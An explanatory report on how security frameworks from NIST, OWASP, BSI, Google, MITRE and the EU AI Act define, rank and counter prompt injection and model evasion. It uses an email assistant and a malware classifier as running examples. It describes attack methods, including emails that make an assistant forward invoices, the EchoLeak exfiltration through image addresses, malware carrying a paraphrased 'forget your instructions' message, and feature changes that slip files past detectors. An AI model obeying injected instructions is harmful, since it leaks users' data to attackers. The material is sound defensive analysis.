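# Prompt injection and model evasion in AI governance and security frameworks

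## The two attacks and the kinds of framework that address them

Prompt injection and model evasion are attacks on deployed AI systems. In a prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that makes a language model act against the intentions of the application's developer or user. In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output, such as a malware detector labeling a malicious file harmless. Both attacks leave the model unchanged and require only control over some of its input.

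Evasion has been studied for longer than prompt injection. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces evasion to theoretical work from 1988 and studies of spam filters from 2004. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022 in a 2025 blog post for the centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Security agencies, standards bodies, volunteer groups and legislators have since published many documents that address one or both attacks. These documents are frameworks in the broad sense of published schemes for handling AI risk.

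Two systems make useful test cases for these frameworks. One is an email assistant, a language model that can read the messages in a user's mailbox and send new ones. The other is a file classifier, which examines each file that arrives on a company's computers and flags any that appear malicious.

### How prompt injection works

Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The application then does the following:

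1. It takes the system prompt, a standing text in which the developer describes the assistant's job and its rules.
2. It appends the user's request.
3. It fetches the new messages and appends their text too.
4. It adds short markers that label each part by its role (system, user or tool) and turns the whole into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments on which a language model operates.
5. It passes the sequence to the model, which predicts a next token, then another, until the output forms an answer or a command, such as a request to send a message.
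6. It carries out the command.

Anyone who can send the user an email can write part of the text that enters at step 3. Suppose an email tells the assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address. That instruction reaches the model as tokens, just as the developer's rules do. David C writes that inside the model there is no "data" or "instructions", only a next token to predict. Training may make the model more likely to follow the rules than the email, but nothing guarantees that it will.

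Role markers don't reliably prevent this, because they are also tokens, and they work only as far as training has taught the model to respond to them. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents the markers for several model families, which use entirely different token sequences for the same role, depending on the template the developers used in training. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested how well models respond to the markers by using probes, small classifiers that read from a model's internal states which role it assigns to a piece of text. Across four model architectures, the style of the text determined which role the model assigned, and the tags gave no reliable boundary, so a model can mistake an email that sounds like a system prompt for a real one.

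Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which force the database engine to treat the input as data whatever it contains. *Input threats*, part of an AI security guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), notes that prompts have no equivalent. NIST also likens prompt injection to SQL injection, but David C objects that the comparison leads developers with a web background to expect a complete fix. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone without the model's privileges can induce it to use them.

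The three accounts agree on the mechanism, so the dispute is about the remedy. The deputy comparison is more useful there because it focuses on what the assistant is able to do. An assistant that can only summarise may mislead its owner, but one that can also send mail can forward private messages to the attacker. In a scenario that NIST describes, it sends the malicious message on to every contact, spreading it like a worm.

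Whether a sentence counts as an injection can depend on the task. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the line "Send the completed report to the address below." The line is content to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. The sender also matters. A request for details of a stock-market listing may be routine from a colleague but an attack from a stranger. A filter that examines only the wording of an email therefore lacks information needed to identify injections.

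### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The invoice attack is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts the instruction in content that the model reads, without using the application. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction, as when an employee tells the assistant to disregard its rules and print its system prompt.

Direct and indirect injection usually harm different people. OWASP observes that the person who types a direct injection also receives the output, so other people are usually unaffected unless several users share a context. NIST points out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the legitimate user. A mailbox owner who asks for a summary, for example, may not notice the attack, because an attacker can write the instruction in white on a white background or place it inside an image. If the instruction reaches the assistant's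 long-term memory or a shared document store, it can take effect in a later session. Chang and colleagues write that indirect injection is widely considered the top security threat to AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own safety rules, such as a rule against giving instructions for building a weapon. A user who coaxes the email assistant into explaining how to make a bomb has jailbroken it. The email that makes the assistant forward invoices is not a jailbreak, because no safety rule forbids forwarding invoices. The problem is that the request came from the email rather than the user. A model can therefore refuse every dangerous request and still be an easy target for injection. An email can also carry a jailbreak, in which case both terms apply, and frameworks draw the line between them in different places.

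### How evasion works

The file classifier does not follow instructions, so an attacker has to mislead it by other means. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, formally describes how such a classifier works. One function turns the file into a list of numbers called features, which might record the file's size or whether it calls a particular Windows function. The model turns the features into a score, which is its estimate of the probability that the file is malicious. The classifier flags the file if the score reaches a threshold, which varies with the deployment.

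In an evasion attack on a model that maps features x to a verdict f(x), the attacker looks for a change d, of size at most e, such that f(x + d) differs from f(x). The altered input is called an adversarial example. The bound e represents whatever limits the attacker. For an image, it may be the amount of change that a person would notice, and for spam, the number of words the sender can replace before the message loses its meaning. An altered malware file must also still do what the original did.

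Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, treat the search as an optimisation problem in which the attacker minimises the classifier's score while staying within a maximum distance of the original sample. They explain that an attacker benefits from going further past the threshold than necessary, because a defender could move the threshold slightly and catch a file that barely passes.

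A small linear classifier shows the arithmetic. Give it three features with weights 2, −3 and 1, and let it flag a file whenever the weighted sum is zero or more. A malicious file with features (0.4, 0.2, 0.3) scores

2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.5

and the classifier flags it. Now allow the attacker to move each feature by at most e. To bring the score down as far as possible, she lowers the features with positive weights and raises the one with the negative weight, each by the full e. The score falls by 2e + 3e + e = 6e. The verdict flips once 6e exceeds 0.5, which happens for any e above about 0.083. With e = 0.1, the features become (0.3, 0.3, 0.2), the score drops to −0.1, and the file passes.

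*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this reasoning to explain why tiny changes can have large effects. The largest possible shift in the score is e times the number of features times their average absolute weight, which is e × 3 × 2 in the example. With 1,000 features of the same average weight, the shift becomes 2,000e, and a change of just over 0.00025 per feature is enough to cancel a score of 0.5. Images and files have many features, so an attacker can shift the score a lot by changing each feature very little.

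Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary images and 99% of the altered ones. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them, and one network they tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Random noise is much less effective because its effects on the score tend to cancel out. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary or noisy data is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on deliberately altered data.

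An attacker cannot change a file as freely as the numbers in the linear example. Biggio and colleagues note that someone altering a malicious PDF cannot feasibly remove content, and that adding content may change several features at once. If the attacker in the linear example can only raise features, the only change that helps her is raising the feature with weight −3. She then needs an e above about 0.167, twice as much as before.

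That makes evasion harder but not impossible. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) describes an attack on a detector that examines a program's imports, the list of Windows functions it declares it may call. The attack only adds imports, so the program still works. Adding 20 imports cut the share of malware the detector caught from 87.5% to 30%. The data set was fairly small, at 3,799 programs, but the method also worked on commercial products. When the researchers submitted real altered files to VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus engines at once, the number of engines that flagged them fell by 54.5% on average.

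Real attackers do not always use optimisation. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the model had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images. A defence that looks only for mathematically optimal changes could miss such attacks.

### What the attacks share and where they differ

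Prompt injection and model evasion both rely on hostile input while the model is in use, so OWASP groups them as "input threats". Some defences work against both. For example, limits on who may query a model, and how often, slow down any attacker who needs many attempts to find an input that works.

When evasion makes a model misjudge an input, the damage depends on what people or other software do with that judgement. A malicious file that a classifier misses may infect a laptop, or a second safeguard may catch it. Prompt injection hijacks the model's behaviour, so the damage can extend to anything the model's tools allow. The extent of an email assistant's permissions therefore matters much more than that of a classifier's, which usually has almost none.

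Model evasion is also easier to measure than prompt injection. A malicious file is malicious whoever opens it, so a tester can count the ones the classifier misses, then increase e and count again. Instructions injected into emails have no comparable scale, because a paraphrase may change every word and leave the effect intact. The right response may also depend on what the user had asked for. Test results for prompt injection therefore depend heavily on which attacks the testers thought to include.

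A single attack can combine prompt injection and evasion. In June 2025 someone uploaded to VirusTotal a piece of malware containing a message for any language model that might analyse it. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reproduces the message, which tells the model to forget its earlier instructions and respond that it has detected no malware. The attacker was apparently using prompt injection to try to evade detection. The attempt failed against both OpenAI models that Check Point Research tried, and the company thought it crude. An attacker can also use evasion to get a prompt injection past a filter, because a filter that screens incoming mail for injected instructions is itself a classifier. A company that uses such a filter to protect its email assistant therefore needs guidance on both attacks.

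### Five kinds of framework

The least demanding kind of framework is the threat catalogue, which names and describes attacks, usually with examples and often with suggested countermeasures. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that relies largely on volunteers, publishes several. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. The NIST taxonomy is also a threat catalogue. According to the OECD, staff of NIST's Computer Security Division and of Northeastern University helped write it, and NIST calls it voluntary guidelines. Catalogues are not binding, but a customer may well ask a supplier which of the listed threats it has dealt with.

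Technical guides go further and advise developers on how to design, build and operate their systems. National cybersecurity agencies write many of them, and David C's post is a short example. In July 2023, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warned that indirect prompt injection is an intrinsic vulnerability of applications with built-in language models. Agencies' advice is influential, especially with public bodies and their suppliers, but it is not binding unless a law or contract refers to it.

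A management standard covers how an organisation identifies its risks, who decides what to do about them, and what records it keeps. It may not mention any specific attack. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, comes from expert committees of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Adoption is voluntary. An organisation can hire an outside auditor to certify that it complies, and customers can require the certificate before doing business with it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework addresses similar topics but offers no certification.

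Control catalogues list individual measures that an organisation can choose from and an auditor can check one by one. The best known, NIST's SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27002, cover information security in general. US federal agencies must apply controls from NIST's catalogue to their own systems, while private companies usually encounter either list through a contract. Because the catalogues are general, they can lack detail specific to AI. For example, OWASP notes that the logging and monitoring entries in ISO/IEC 27002 cover the monitoring of AI systems in principle but contain no detail on the patterns that attacks on a model produce.

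Only laws are directly binding. Legislatures write them, and regulators or courts enforce them, with fines in the case of the European Union's AI Act. Laws tend to state the required result in general terms and leave the method to technical standards, so a developer who reads only the law may learn that a system must be secure but not how to secure it.

The boundary between voluntary and binding texts is blurred in practice. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) describes NIST's risk management framework as "soft law". Insurers or courts may expect a developer to show reasonable use of the framework as part of due care, and legislators sometimes make voluntary guidance binding by requiring an industry to comply with a particular standard.

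### What makes guidance actionable

Legal force and practical usefulness are separate matters, since a binding text can be vague and a voluntary one precise. Someone who has to protect the email assistant or the file classifier needs to ask six things of any framework:

1. Does the text name the threat?
2. Does it name a control, meaning a specific measure that prevents, detects or limits the attack?
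3. Does it say how to build the control?
4. Does it say how to test it?
5. Does it assign responsibility, for instance to the model's provider or to the company that deploys it?
6. Does it state the control's limits?

OWASP's entry on input segregation, the practice of marking untrusted text inside a prompt, names indirect prompt injection as the threat and recommends consistent markers that are hard to forge. It advises providers who leave this task to deployers to tell them so clearly. It also warns that models may still act on marked text, but it gives no procedure for testing whether the markers work with a given model. This is a serious gap because a hijacked assistant or a misled classifier produces no error message, so an untested control can fail for months before anyone notices.

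In 2022, Barrett and colleagues drew up criteria for deciding which recommendations on catastrophic AI risks were ready to go into NIST's framework. They wanted guidance to be based on specific best practices and to be clear and easy to use, as confirmed by reviewers and users. It had to fit with a company's existing risk management, the AI system's life cycle and other standards. It also had to be measurable or at least documentable, so that programmers could test it or auditors could review it.

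These criteria and the six questions both cover naming controls and checking them, but the criteria leave out who is responsible and where a measure fails. Documentation is also a weaker requirement than a test under attack, because a company can document that it installed an injection filter without finding out whether the filter stops injections. Barrett and colleagues do consider cost and compatibility, which the six questions leave out and which may well decide whether a company adopts a measure.

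They also hoped for guidance that would stay usable for ten years. That is reasonable for a risk management process, but a list of suspicious phrases would be outdated long before then. They saw a problem with asking for more detail, since instructions precise enough for one industry may be unusable in another. The same problem is likely to arise between an email assistant and a file classifier because they are so different.

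## How frameworks define the attacks and why they rank them high

Frameworks define "evasion" differently, and one of them includes prompt injection in the term. Each framework's controls follow from its definitions, so a company that wants advice on its email assistant and its file classifier needs to check what the terms cover before it compares recommendations.

### What the definitions cover

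NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), first divides AI systems into predictive ones, such as classifiers, and generative ones, such as chatbots. It puts evasion under predictive AI and prompt injection under generative AI. Within each category, it sorts attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants and controls, and how much the attacker knows about the model.

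Vassilev and colleagues define evasion as an attempt to produce inputs whose "classification can be changed" to any class the attacker wants, "often with only minimal perturbation" (very small alterations). The word "classification" ties evasion to models that sort their inputs. The word "often" allows for larger changes, and Vassilev and colleagues include the masks and wigs people wore to fool a face recognition service. A team that tests its file classifier only against tiny changes would miss some of what NIST counts as evasion.

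Prompt injection is direct when the attacker is the system's main user and indirect when the attacker is a third party. Vassilev and colleagues list evasion only as a violation of integrity, meaning that the system gives wrong results. They list indirect injection under availability and privacy as well, since an email containing injected instructions could also stop an assistant from working or make it leak messages. They also list direct injection under misuse, which covers users who want the model to produce something its owner has forbidden.

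The two headings partly overlap. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, for example, but also list jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection. Their section on evasion includes an attack on chatbots that replaces a forbidden word with a picture made of text characters, which most people would call a jailbreak. They also note that generative models can do predictive work, such as judging a text's sentiment. If a company uses a language model as its spam filter, an email that tricks the filter could count as evasion, because it changes a classification, or as prompt injection, because it does so with an instruction.

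OWASP avoids this problem in its AI Exchange, an online security guide, by grouping attacks by when they happen. Its *Input threats* category covers any attack that uses crafted inputs to a deployed system. This includes evasion, described as "bypassing decisions", and prompt injection, described as "manipulating behaviour of GenAI systems". OWASP has since added a separate entry for forging or altering the structured messages that agents exchange. Other frameworks might classify these attacks as indirect injection.

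OWASP also publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks in software built on large language models. The 2026 edition defines prompt injection as input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). This is broader than NIST's definition because it requires no attacker. For example, an employee could accidentally cause a prompt injection by pasting in a document that contains an instruction.

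Germany's BSI defines evasion most broadly. Its guidance on language models groups prompt injections, jailbreaks and adversarial attacks together as "evasion attacks". This makes some sense because none of them alters the model itself. The BSI would therefore classify the email requesting invoices as an evasion attack, but NIST would not.

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) lists prompt injection and model evasion as separate risks, and defines evasion as small changes to an input that cause a model to make a wrong inference. MITRE's ATLAS also has separate entries for model evasion, prompt injection and jailbreaking.

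The EU AI Act names evasion but doesn't mention prompt injection. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls "adversarial examples or model evasion". Whether this includes prompt injection depends on what counts as a mistake. An assistant that forwards invoices because of an instruction in an email has arguably made one, even though it followed the instruction correctly. The article also requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. That wording fits indirect injection well, but direct injection less so, since the person typing may be an authorised user.

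Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, take a middle position. They regard both attacks as manipulation of inputs but write that attacks on image classifiers "differ fundamentally" from prompt injections. Their catalogue has 19 attacker objectives and 40 techniques, with direct prompt injection under the objective "goal hijacking". They also grade several frameworks on seven areas of coverage. Cisco's is the only one with a "yes" in every area, but Cisco made the comparison itself. Some of the grades are out of date. For example, Chang, Saade and colleagues mark OWASP as not covering multimodal threats, but the software vendor Respan notes that the 2026 list includes instructions hidden in images and audio files.

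| Framework | What "evasion" covers | Where prompt injection belongs |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Altered inputs that change a predictive model's classification | Under generative AI, as direct or indirect injection |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Inputs that get past a model's decision | Next to evasion, as another input threat |
| BSI | Prompt injections, jailbreaks and adversarial attacks | Within evasion |
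| Google SAIF | Small input changes that cause wrong inferences | A separate risk |
| EU AI Act | Inputs designed to make a model err | Not named |

### How a shared word leads to the wrong controls

Readers who look up "evasion" in both the BSI's advice and NIST's taxonomy can choose the wrong defences, because the BSI's advice on "evasion attacks" is written for language models and NIST's measures are meant for classifiers. A company that wants to protect its email assistant, for example, would find NIST's advice on training classifiers with altered samples, averaging their answers over noisy inputs and verifying them mathematically. None of these measures limits what the assistant can do after it reads a malicious email. The company needs the entry on "indirect prompt injection", which is in a different chapter. Similarly, the owner of a file classifier could mistakenly follow the BSI's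 guidance for language models.

Rate limits, which OWASP recommends for input threats in general, can protect one system and do almost nothing for the other. OWASP estimates that an attacker who knows nothing about a model needs thousands of queries to evade it. At one query per minute, 10,000 queries would take about a week, which gives the defender time to notice. Vassilev and colleagues put the typical number for recent techniques below 1,000, which would take less than 17 hours at the same rate. Someone attacking the email assistant may need only one email, and OWASP warns that rate limits do not affect single-attempt attacks such as prompt injection.

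Rate limits do not fully protect the file classifier either. An attacker can test altered files on a similar model of her own and send only the finished ones, so she makes no experimental queries to the target. OWASP also makes an exception to rate limits for security monitoring that has to analyse all traffic, and a malware detector cannot stop checking files once it reaches a limit.

A safer way to match frameworks is to compare what the attacker controls and what the model's output can cause. NIST's taxonomy helps with the first because it records the access each attack requires. Indirect injection requires control of a resource the model reads. Evasion requires control of the sample the model classifies, and black-box evasion, in which the attacker knows nothing about how the model works, also requires query access. These requirements apply whatever another framework calls the attack.

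Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a review by a security testing company, describes an appendix that OWASP added to its new list to help with the matching. The appendix maps the list's ten risks to nine external frameworks and names the version of each. The owner of the email assistant can start there, but the appendix is of little use to the owner of the file classifier because none of the ten risks is evasion.

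### The defences in NIST's taxonomy and their limits

Vassilev and colleagues identify three kinds of defence against evasion that have proved resilient. One is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered samples during training and add them to the data with the correct labels. The stronger the attacks they use, the more resilient the model becomes. However, generating so many samples takes a lot of computation, and the model usually becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs.

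Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. For some inputs, this makes it possible to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the result. Size here means the distance between the lists of numbers that represent the inputs. An attacker may make changes to a file that are large by this measure and still leave the program working, as the attack that added imports to malware demonstrated, and the guarantee would not cover those changes.

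Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check how a network behaves across a whole range of inputs. It can offer strong assurance, but it takes a lot of computation, scales poorly and supports only some of the operations that networks perform. Vassilev and colleagues note that other fields with formal methods, such as avionics, use them mainly where regulations require it.

Many other defences have failed. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and another that circumvented 13 defences by designing an attack for each. They therefore recommend adaptive attacks as the standard test for defences. Adding a separate detector does not avoid the difficulty, because research has shown that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.

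The list of defences against direct prompt injection is longer and less settled. Developers can train a model to resist attacks, then look for remaining weaknesses with automated tests, expert attackers and bug bounties. Whoever runs the application can do several things:

- put tags around user text, or paraphrase the text before the model reads it
- run several altered copies of a prompt and combine the answers
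- screen inputs and outputs with another model
- log activity and ban users who attack the system
- restrict the number of queries and the settings that users can change

Vassilev and colleagues note drawbacks to many of these defenses. Paraphrasing can make the model perform worse, and running several copies of a prompt multiplies the expense. A model that screens for attacks can itself be attacked, and may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

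For indirect injection, they add training that teaches a model to trust some sources of instructions more than others, filters that remove instructions from third-party content, and markers that set untrusted text apart. They conclude that current measures do not offer full protection, so designers may want to assume that injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted material. One option is to use several models with different permissions so that, for example, the model that reads incoming mail cannot send any. Another is to let the model reach untrusted sources only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

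Some of the limits they describe are mathematical. One result is that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Training that only makes the behaviour rarer therefore leaves the model vulnerable. Another is that no model-based detector can prevent every impermissible output. Neither result shows how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works. Vassilev and colleagues still see value in adversarial testing, since it can close off many routes of attack and make an attack take more effort than most attackers will put in. They advise organisations that give models high-stakes work not to rely on testing alone.

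A company also has to decide how much ordinary performance it will give up for security. Suppose it has three file classifiers to choose from. The first correctly classifies 98% of ordinary files and 40% of altered ones, the second 94% and 70%, and the third 93% and 60%. The company can discard the third, because the second is better on both measures. The choice between the other two depends on how many attacks the company expects and how much harm a false alarm would do. Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences in this way but do not say how much risk is acceptable, because the answer varies too much between uses.

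According to the taxonomy, researchers also test defences under such different assumptions that the results are often impossible to compare. This limits its use to practitioners. The taxonomy names the threats and many controls and is unusually frank about where those controls fail, but someone who wants to build or test a control will mostly have to follow its references to the research literature.

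### How OWASP ranked prompt injection first

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications again ranks prompt injection first in its latest edition, released on 3 August (OWASP, 2026). Earlier rankings depended entirely on expert judgement. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, said in the OWASP announcement that the project tested that judgement against thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition. NIST's taxonomy does not rank the attacks.

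According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project team gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to read them, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote made up three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data one-quarter. Invicti gives the same figures. The project leaders wanted the data to be able to move an entry when experience and opinion differed widely, but they did not want one noisy year of records to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

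An example with invented scores makes the effect of the weights clear. Suppose every risk has a vote score and an incident score between 0 and 1. Practitioners fear risk A more than any other, but it rarely appears in the records, so it scores 1.0 and 0.1. Risk B worries them less and appears often, so it scores 0.7 and 0.9. The blended scores are

A: 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775

B: 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.750

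Risk A ranks narrowly above risk B, although B's incident score is nine times as high. With equal weights, B would lead by 0.80 to 0.55. B ranks first whenever the vote's share of the weight is below about 73%, so the ranking here depends on a weight that someone chose by judgement.

Prompt injection resembles risk A. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not have made its top ten if ranked on incidents alone. This is more striking because OWASP's broad definition includes accidents, which should raise the incident count.

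Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, and it rose from ninth to seventh on the list. Excessive agency, the risk that a system has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs, climbed from sixth to third. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, said in OWASP's announcement that the vote and the incident record matched most clearly on this risk.

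### Why prompt injection is rare in the incident data

OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect". It argues that because security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, fewer clean exploits reach a public database, so the count understates the risk. Invicti concludes that low counts mean the defences are working.

That is hard to reconcile with the rest of OWASP's advice. The list mainly recommends assuming that the model will be fooled and designing the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, defences can explain the low count only where they limit the damage after a model has been fooled. Some companies probably have such defences, but excessive agency ranks third because many others give their agents too much access, and those companies should be having many injection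 incidents.

The explanation is also difficult to disprove, because a high count would have confirmed that prompt injection is dangerous, while OWASP takes a low count as a sign that people are defending against it. Better evidence would be a count of blocked attempts, or a comparison between companies with strong and weak defences. If defences are keeping the count low, the well-defended companies should see many attempts but few successes, and the others should see many successes.

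Alternatively, the vote may overstate the risk. Mend.io, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, argues that practitioners are used to thinking about attackers, while the most expensive failures in the record had no attacker and happened because other software acted on a model's wrong answer. People who spend their days stopping attacks may well overrate them. The claim about expense is weaker, because the published comparison concerns how often incidents occur, and one stolen mailbox may cost more than many wrong answers. Mend.io also sells products that check AI-written code, so it has an interest in drawing attention to errors.

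The way databases record incidents may also explain some of the gap. A vulnerability database lists flaws in products, so an attack on an assistant that a company built for itself may never appear there. Victims may not notice an injection. The categories also overlap, so if an email makes an assistant leak private data, whoever classifies the incident could reasonably file it under prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency.

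EchoLeak, the best-known prompt injection flaw in a commercial product, illustrates these problems. The company Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents, and published its findings in June 2025. An attacker only had to send the user an email. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with confidential material and follow the email's instructions to put the material into the address of an image. The user's software then tried to load the image, which sent the material to the attacker without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but the email got past it because the text appeared to address a human reader.

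Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. Researchers demonstrated the vulnerability in a widely used product before any known criminal use. It has one entry in the public vulnerability database, CVE-2025-32711, regardless of how many people were exposed. Microsoft describes it as involving both command injection and information disclosure, so it could fit either of the top two risks on OWASP's list.

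EchoLeak supports OWASP's view that a small number of records can hide a serious risk. It is weaker support for the idea that strong defences explain the small number, since the filter failed and outside researchers happened to find the problem first. The incident data is weak evidence either way about how dangerous prompt injection is. The better argument for ranking it first is that language models have no reliable way to separate instructions from data, and more and more of them can take actions based on their input. A company whose assistant answers questions using only the company's own trusted documents could reasonably worry more about misinformation.

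### Evasion has no comparable ranking

The closest equivalent for classifiers is OWASP's older Machine Learning Security Top 10. Its 2023 draft ranks "input manipulation", which includes adversarial examples, first. But the list never got past draft version 0.3, and an anonymous reference page, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, describes it as dormant. Nobody has checked its order against thousands of incidents, as OWASP did for language models. ATLAS does not rank its techniques, and NIST's Cyber AI Profile assigns priorities to security outcomes rather than attacks.

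A company that uses OWASP's current list to set its security budget could therefore overlook its file classifier. That would be a mistake. The list doesn't rank attacks on classifiers because attention has shifted to chatbots, but Vassilev and colleagues observed in March 2025 that most industrial uses of AI were still predictive.

They also document evasion by real criminals. ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of someone else in order to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. In a later case, federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man got fake driver's licences through ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud. He used various wigs to deceive the face recognition system.

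Several other well-known evasion cases are research demonstrations. Researchers found a way to get malware past an AI detector from the security company Cylance. Others trained a copy of Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned from it to attack the real one. Vassilev and colleagues note that these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild.

The ID.me figure counts attempts the company caught, so it is little help in estimating how many succeeded. It does show how often people tried, and the debate over prompt injection lacks a similar count.

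## Controls listed by OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and Google

The organisations that name and rank the two attacks also list controls against them. OWASP includes controls in its Top 10 lists and, at greater length, in its AI Exchange. MITRE's ATLAS links each attack to a set of mitigations, and Google's SAIF also lists who can apply each control. All of these catalogues include controls that apply to the email assistant, but the Top 10 lists don't cover the file classifier.

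### OWASP's Top 10 lists

OWASP's main advice in the 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications is to design for a compromised model. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, project leads Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros tell developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and instead to strengthen the system around the model so that a fooled model can do little damage. For example, the developer of an email assistant should assume that some email will eventually take control of it, and decide beforehand what the assistant will be able to do then.

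The 2025 edition already listed seven measures against prompt injection:

- state the model's role and limits in the system prompt
- specify an output format and check it with ordinary code
- filter inputs and outputs
- give the application only the access it needs, and keep its credentials away from the model
- require a person to approve high-risk actions
- separate and label content from outside sources
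- attack the system regularly to test it

Some of these controls, such as the system prompt and the labels around outside text, work only if the model follows them. Access limits and human approval still work after a prompt injection in an email succeeds, because ordinary software or a person enforces them. The 2026 advice is a reason to spend most effort on these two controls.

The most concrete instructions are in a different entry, on excessive agency. In the 2025 edition, OWASP illustrated this risk with an assistant much like the one here. It only needs to summarise mail, but its mail plugin can also send messages, so a malicious email gets it to forward sensitive information. OWASP recommended a plugin that can only read mail, a login with read-only permission, and a rule that the user reviews and sends every message the assistant drafts. It added that limiting how fast the assistant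 can send messages would reduce the damage. A developer can build all of these controls and easily check them, for instance by trying to send a message with the assistant's credentials and confirming that the attempt fails at the mail server.

Preventing EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that leaked data through the address of an image, would have required guidance from yet another OWASP entry, "improper output handling", which covers the unsafe use of a model's output. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists this entry last of the ten. Anyone who reads only the top entry would miss both this guidance and the advice on permissions.

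Invicti reports that OWASP widened the prompt injection entry in the 2026 edition to include attacks that cross between media, such as text and images, and attacks that persist in a model's memory. A filter that checks only the text of incoming mail now covers less of the entry. OWASP has also made its advice on sensitive information disclosure easier to adopt. Infosecurity Magazine describes a tiered set of mitigations that a security team can implement gradually.

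By the six questions for actionable guidance, the OWASP list does well on naming the threat and the controls. In the 2025 edition, OWASP also acknowledged that it was unclear whether any foolproof way to prevent prompt injection exists. The edition was weaker on testing, because OWASP told developers to simulate attacks but not how many to try or what result would be good enough. OWASP also addressed its measures to developers in general, without dividing them between the company that trains a model and the company that builds an assistant on it.

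OWASP has a separate list for agents. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the first Top 10 for Agentic Applications to 9 December 2025 and describes it as covering autonomous behaviour, while the older list covers model behaviour. The entry closest to prompt injection is "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to achieve. OWASP's measures again include least privilege and human approval, and extend approval to changes of goal. Developers should lock the agent's system prompt and formally review any change to it. Before a high-impact action, the system should check that the action still matches what the user asked for.

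That last check suits the email assistant well, because a request to forward invoices does not match a user's request for a summary. The check is harder to build than a read-only login, though, because software has to judge what the user meant. If another language model does the judging, an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

### The OWASP AI Exchange

The OWASP AI Exchange gives each control its own entry, and every entry explains what the control is for, when it applies, how to implement it, how much risk it removes and where it fails. Each entry also compares the control with entries in general security standards. The entries cover most of the six questions, so the Exchange is a better working document than the Top 10 lists.

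For prompt injection, the Exchange arranges defences in layers. The first is model training, followed by filters on inputs and outputs, then oversight by people and software. The remaining layers increasingly restrict the assistant's rights, first to those its user has, then to those the current task needs, and finally to the moments when it needs them.

An assistant that inherits the mailbox owner's rights can carry out the invoice attack, because the owner is allowed to forward invoices. A stricter layer that limits rights by task would stop the attack, because summarising mail doesn't require sending any.

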